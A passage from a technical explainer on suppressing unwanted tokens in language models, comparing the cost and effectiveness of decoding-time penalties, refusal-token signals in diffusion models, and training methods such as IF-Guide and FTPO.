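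Phrase bans face a similar difficulty, since the last missing word of a banned phrase may be in the middle.

Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Token Positions*, studied when refusals emerge in two such models, LLaDA-8B-Instruct and Dream-v0-Instruct-7B. When the models received harmful requests, words such as "sorry" were most often the leading prediction within the first 8% of steps and near the start of the response. The researchers also compiled a longer list of refusal tokens by finding those that safety training had made more likely. They counted a refusal signal whenever a listed token was the leading prediction at one of the first 16 positions:

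| | Signal appeared | Refusal token committed | Average persistence of the signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA, safe answers | 100% | 98% | 21.3 steps |
| LLaDA, unsafe answers | 98% | 4.1% | 7.4 steps |
| Dream, safe answers | 100% | 100% | 18.8 steps |
| Dream, unsafe answers | 96% | 2% | 4.9 steps |

So in almost every unsafe answer, a refusal token was briefly the top prediction, but other tokens became more likely before the decoder could commit it. Committing "sorry" or "can't" in the earliest steps made unsafe answers less common, but committing them later had little effect, so a penalty on harmful continuations would probably have to act early too.

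The signal rates may be too high, because the list for Dream includes ordinary words such as "really" and "information". Wang and colleagues removed tokens that were also common in responses to harmless prompts, but those prompts were programming tasks, and responses to them would rarely contain such words.

They also tested a decoding rule that commits a refusal token if the signal stays strong for three steps in a row. HarmBench is the fairest test because they had not used its prompts to compile their token lists. Unsafe responses fell from 28.75% to 23.25% for LLaDA and from 10% to 5.25% for Dream. Accuracy on school mathematics and news classification barely changed, but those tests do not measure over-refusal.

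## What do these methods cost to run, and when is it better to train the penalty into the model?

Applying a penalty at every token requires extra computation. Some methods add almost none, while others make generation hundreds of times slower. Training the penalty into the model's weights avoids this computation during generation, but makes the penalty harder to change.

### What a second opinion costs per token

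A base model computes its logits in one forward pass, a single run through the network. The cost of a penalty depends mostly on how many more passes it needs. *SyRuP* (2026) timed several methods on a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters:

| Extra work at each token | Time per token | Relative to base | Peak memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.4 ms | 1 | 2.9 GB |
| Small scoring network that reads h | 25.5 ms | 1.04 | 3.1 GB |
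| Second pass through the base model with another prompt | 49.1 ms | 2.0 | 3.0 GB |
| Second language model that scores tokens (GenARM) | 68.2 ms | 2.8 | 6.4 GB |
| Reward model run on candidate tokens (ARGS) | 125.0 ms | 5.1 | 10.2 GB |
| Search through possible continuations with a reward model (DeAL) | 410.3 ms | 16.8 | 10.4 GB |

The task was to follow a developer's standing instructions, but a toxicity penalty of the same design would need about the same amount of computation. The small network needed the least computation and, used alone, raised the average rating from 3.25 to 3.43 out of 5, while the second pass raised it to 3.68.

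The small network is fast because it evaluates h once to score every token. SASA and the value filter score the text with a candidate token already added, so the base model has to process that candidate first. The value filter limits this extra computation by testing one candidate at a time. If the first one passes, the decoder can reuse that computation to predict the next token, so only rejected candidates waste computation.

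*ADTGuard* (2026) measures the time added by checking each token once, after the model has written it. On Qwen3-8B, the check added 2.33 ms per token and lengthened a 1,024-token request from 19.3 to 21.7 seconds, or 12%. ADTGuard only monitors the text, so a penalty that used this check to compare several candidates would add more overhead.

How much a second model slows decoding depends on its size relative to the base model. Liu and colleagues measured 0.094 seconds for a 20-token continuation from GPT-2 Large alone, 0.186 with their smallest expert and anti-expert added, and 0.334 with the largest. The small pair together had a third as many parameters as the base model but nearly doubled the time, probably because even a small network has to run its layers in sequence.

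The extra time can be slight when the base model is much larger than the model run beside it. *Anchored Decoding* (2026) ran a 1.8-billion-parameter model beside the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 to reduce copying of protected text. This added 2.6% to the computation and made generation take about 1.1 times as long. An anti-expert of that size should add about as little computation and time, but Niu and colleagues found that anti-experts became less effective as the base model grew larger relative to them.

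Chittepu and colleagues used LARA to choose among 20 complete responses, which takes 20 times the work of generating one, although the base model can write them in parallel. Chawla and colleagues report that AlignBeam increased the time per response on Llama-3.1-8B from 3.3 to 16.9 seconds, partly because it also generates several candidates. Completing the three candidates accounts for about 69% of its running time. A version with one candidate and three steered tokens took about twice as long as the base model and kept roughly 80% of the safety benefit.

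These ratios reflect more than the extra work. In the same tests, a forced opening took 2.4 to 3.2 times as long as the base model, even though it adds no second model. Differences in response length or test software probably explain part of that slowdown.

### Gradients, backtracking and masks

PPLM is far slower because it uses gradients, which show how a small change in each of a network's internal numbers would affect a result. For every token, it works as follows:

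1. The base model processes the prefix, and a toxicity classifier reads its internal numbers.
2. A backward pass through the network calculates which changes to those numbers would make the classifier's toxicity estimate fall.
3. The program shifts the numbers slightly in that direction and repeats the process. Liu and colleagues used 10 rounds.
4. The base model computes its logits from the altered numbers, and the decoder draws a token.

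In 2020, Gehman and colleagues measured 14 seconds per generation for PPLM, compared with 0.2 seconds for GPT-2. A year later, Liu and colleagues found a larger gap, with PPLM taking 25.39 seconds, 270 times as long as GPT-2 Large's 0.094 seconds.

Newer methods use gradients more sparingly. The method in *Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment* also runs backward passes, but it intervenes only where the base model is uncertain. On short responses, it took about as long as generating several complete responses and choosing one. On two tests with longer responses, it was among the fastest methods.

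Backtracking is slow because the model has to rewrite parts of the text. The Antislop sampler lowered throughput, the number of tokens a server produces per second, by 69% with a list of 1,000 patterns and by 96% with 8,000, so the same amount of text takes about 3 and 25 times as long, respectively. Paech and colleagues describe these as worst-case figures, since few applications need such long lists. Their software also checks for patterns only after generating each chunk of text, so it discards more text than necessary.

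Masks slow generation much less. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) tested a JSON grammar on current serving software that prepares the mask while the model is computing. With eight simultaneous requests, throughput fell from 1,155 to 908 tokens per second for Qwen3-8B and from 1,121 to 1,063 for Llama-3.1-8B. The researchers had predicted a drop of at least half. A hard constraint can therefore be among the fastest methods or the slowest, depending on whether it blocks a token in advance or makes the model rewrite text.

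### What access each method needs

Many of these methods are unavailable to customers of a hosted model, whatever they are willing to pay for computation:

| Access to the base model | Methods it allows |
|---|---|
| Finished text | Choosing among several responses, as in LARA |
| A logit-bias setting | Token bans and fixed penalties |
| Probabilities of the likeliest tokens, and a way to continue from any prefix | DExperts, FUDGE, ARGS and the Antislop sampler |
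| h or other hidden states | SASA, LTLA and the value filter |
| Hidden states and gradients | PPLM |
| Weights that the developer can change | The training methods below |

The Antislop sampler works with any service that uses OpenAI's format for text completion and returns the probabilities of the most likely tokens. The sampler stores these probabilities, so it can draw a replacement token without another request.

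Providers such as Microsoft and Anthropic have restricted decoder settings on some models, but their customers can still generate several responses and choose among them. Anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own hardware can use every method in the table.

### Unlikelihood training

Ordinary training adjusts a model's weights to reduce −ln p for each token in a text, where p is the probability the model gave that token. This makes the token more likely in similar contexts. Unlikelihood training does the reverse for tokens that someone has marked as unwanted, by reducing

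−ln(1 − p)

This loss is 0.69 when "idiot" has a probability of 0.50, and 0.05 when the probability is 0.05. Its gradient with respect to the token's logit equals the token's probability p, so training pushes the logit down less as the token becomes rarer. According to Paech and colleagues, Welleck and colleagues introduced the method in 2020 to discourage behaviour such as repetitive loops, and other researchers later extended it to problems in dialogue.

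The formula doesn't determine which tokens to mark. A list of words would ignore context, which is also a blocklist's weakness.

### IF-Guide: finding the tokens that teach toxicity

Coalson, Bae and colleagues (2025), in *IF-GUIDE*, select tokens by their estimated effect on the model. They use influence functions, which estimate how giving a training example more weight would change a model's output. The method has four steps:

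1. It collects toxic and non-toxic continuations of prompts. For each group, it computes the average gradient, the direction in which the weights would have to move to make those continuations more likely.
2. It scores every token in the training data by how much learning that token would favour the toxic continuations over the non-toxic ones.
3. It ranks documents by how many high-scoring tokens they contain and how high those scores are. Working down the ranking, it selects these tokens and their immediate neighbours until it has 2% of the training data.
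4. It trains the model normally on all other tokens and penalises it for predicting the selected ones.

Comparing the two groups serves the same purpose as the expert in DExperts. Without the non-toxic group, many high scores went to punctuation and words such as "the", which occur in toxic text but don't make it toxic.

The penalty matters as well as the selection. In an earlier test that used only the toxic group and scored whole documents, Coalson and colleagues removed the highest-scoring half of the training data, which reduced toxicity by only 33% and raised perplexity by 21%.

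For each selected token, the training loss adds ln p, where p is the probability the model gives that token. This term falls without limit as p approaches zero. It is −0.7 at a probability of 0.50, −4.6 at 0.01 and −9.2 at 0.0001. Unlike unlikelihood training, this method keeps pushing down tokens that are already improbable, which could contribute to the drop in fluency.

Coalson and colleagues compared IF-Guide with RAD, which steers during decoding, and with direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the weights on pairs of preferred and rejected responses. These are the results for Pythia-1B, a small open model, with 25 continuations per prompt:

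| | Toxicity probability, toxic prompts | Toxicity probability, non-toxic prompts | Accuracy at predicting a passage's last word |
|---|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 0.848 | 0.335 | 50.9% |
| DPO | 0.692 | 0.174 | 54.4% |
| RAD | 0.254 | 0.022 | 52.2% |
| IF-Guide | 0.101 | 0.029 | 46.4% |
| IF-Guide with RAD | 0.037 | 0.003 | 47.4% |

IF-Guide reduced toxicity much more than RAD on toxic prompts and slightly less on non-toxic ones, but it also lowered accuracy. The Detoxify classifier both selected the example continuations and scored the results, which may favour IF-Guide. IF-Guide's lead was smaller when a separate classifier measured implicit toxicity. Over all prompts, the toxicity probability was 0.563 without treatment, 0.278 with RAD and 0.230 with IF-Guide.

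Training Pythia-1B with the penalty from the start raised its perplexity on web text from 18.7 to 22.2. Applying the penalty to finished models, with up to 800 million tokens of further training, raised perplexity much less, by at most 0.5%. It also reduced toxicity probabilities by a factor of 3.9 to 8.3.

Finding the tokens takes a lot of computing time. Scoring a billion tokens with Llama-3.2-1B would take 145 hours on one H100, a high-end graphics processor. Using faster arithmetic and scoring with a 160-million-parameter model instead reduced this to 7.5 hours, with little difference in the results. At that rate, a trillion tokens would take 7,500 processor-hours, which a large company could afford. But Coalson and colleagues tested models of at most 2.8 billion parameters and consider the method impractical at commercial scale, where scoring with such a small model might not work.

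### FTPO: moving only a few logits

Final Token Preference Optimization (FTPO) trains a model's weights so that it avoids a list of overused phrases. Paech and colleagues get the training data from the Antislop sampler. Each time the sampler goes back to the start of a listed phrase, it records the text before the phrase, the rejected token and several plausible alternatives. After "Once upon a time, Princess", the rejected token might be "Elara" and the alternatives "Nadia" and "Freya".

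The training loss has three parts:

- **Preference.** Each alternative's logit should exceed the rejected token's by a margin m. If the lead is Δ, the loss for that alternative is ln(1 + e^(m − Δ)). The method averages these losses, giving less weight to alternatives that are close to the margin and none to those that have reached it.
- **A loose anchor for the rejected and alternative tokens.** Their logits can move a certain distance from their original values without a penalty. Beyond that, the loss grows with the square of the excess.
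- **A tight anchor for all other tokens.** Any change in their logits adds its square to the loss.

Suppose m is 2 and the logits are 5 for "Elara", 4 for "Nadia" and 6 for "Freya". "Nadia" trails "Elara" by 1, so its loss is 3.05 with a weight of 1. "Freya" leads "Elara" by 1, so its loss is 1.31 with a weight of 0.5. The weighted average is 2.47. Once "Freya" leads by 2, it no longer affects this part of the loss.

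The anchors apply to logits because probabilities must sum to one. Lowering the probability of "Elara" raises the probability of every other token, even if their logits stay the same. A penalty on changes in probability would therefore cause training to change unrelated logits to offset this.

In one test on Gemma-3-12B, training lowered the logits of rejected tokens by an average of 3.93, raised those of the alternatives by 1.23 and lowered those of all other tokens by only 0.26. This made the odds of an alternative over the rejected token about 170 times higher. Effectively removing the margin's cut-off made the model collapse into repeating single words, and its writing score fell from 67.9 to 19.6.

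Paech and colleagues also trained Gemma-3-12B with DPO on the same tokens. With 8,000 patterns, the results were:

| | Original model | FTPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reduction in listed patterns | | 83.4% | 81.4% |
| Writing quality | 67.8 | 67.5 | 54.6 |
| Quality of long stories | 51.3 | 52.3 | 26.9 |
| Variety of vocabulary (original = 100) | 100 | 95.1 | 73.9 |
| School mathematics | 88.8% | 88.9% | 86.4% |

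FTPO and DPO suppressed about the same share of patterns, but DPO damaged the writing far more. Part of this gap depends on DPO's β parameter, which limits how far training can move the model and was set to 0.1 in the table. In a test with 1,000 patterns, raising β to 1 kept the loss of quality below 1%, but lowered suppression to 74.7%, compared with 94.4% for FTPO. A higher β in the table's comparison would therefore probably have preserved quality but suppressed fewer patterns than FTPO.

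FTPO was less successful on Llama-3.3-70B, which tended to become repetitive during this kind of training. Paech and colleagues had to restrict training to the final layer, which produces the logits, and suppression reached only 66% with a list of 1,000 patterns. A trained penalty can therefore need retuning for each base model. Neither FTPO result matches the sampler, which removes listed patterns completely.

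### Choosing between decoding and training

Training becomes more attractive as a model produces more text. Coalson and colleagues greatly reduced toxicity with about 400 million tokens of further training. If a backward pass takes twice the work of a forward pass, that training used as much computation as 1.2 billion forward passes. A decoding penalty that adds one full pass per token would use the same amount after 1.2 billion tokens, or 1.2 million responses of 1,000 tokens. This leaves out the computation needed to find the toxic tokens, but a busy service would still reach that point quickly. A small scoring network that adds only 4% of a forward pass per token would reach it after 30 billion tokens.

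Methods that take less computation to run don't always give better results. In the DExperts experiment, further training on non-toxic text didn't increase generation time, but it reduced toxicity much less than DExperts, which took 3.6 times as long as the base model. However, the training method IF-Guide beat the decoding method RAD on toxic prompts, and Safe RLHF, also a training method, did better overall than the decoding methods in the LARA tests. The choice of training method seems to matter at least as much as the choice between training and decoding.

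Decoding penalties are easier to change than trained ones. An operator can correct a list, lower the strength or switch the penalty off for one group of users, and the change applies from the next response. Mistakes are easy to undo because the original weights stay intact. Adjusting a trained penalty usually takes another round of training and testing, though it can be possible to remove the penalty without retraining. FTPO, for example, uses LoRA, a technique that stores the changes to the weights as a separate add-on. Leaving out the add-on restores the original model, but removing one phrase from the list would require training a new add-on.

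Anyone who downloads published weights can leave out a decoding penalty, but a trained penalty stays in the model unless someone trains it away. A trained penalty may also offer some resistance to attack. Coalson and colleagues searched for text that would make versions of Pythia-410M produce toxic continuations. The attack succeeded in 39% to 43% of cases against the original model and the one trained with DPO, but in 22% against the one trained with IF-Guide.

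Developers can also combine decoding penalties with training. Adding RAD to IF-Guide made Pythia-1B less toxic than either did alone, but it also brought back RAD's extra computation during decoding. FTPO uses the two approaches in sequence. A developer can test a list with the slow sampler, correct it until the output is acceptable, and then train the model on the replacements that the sampler found.
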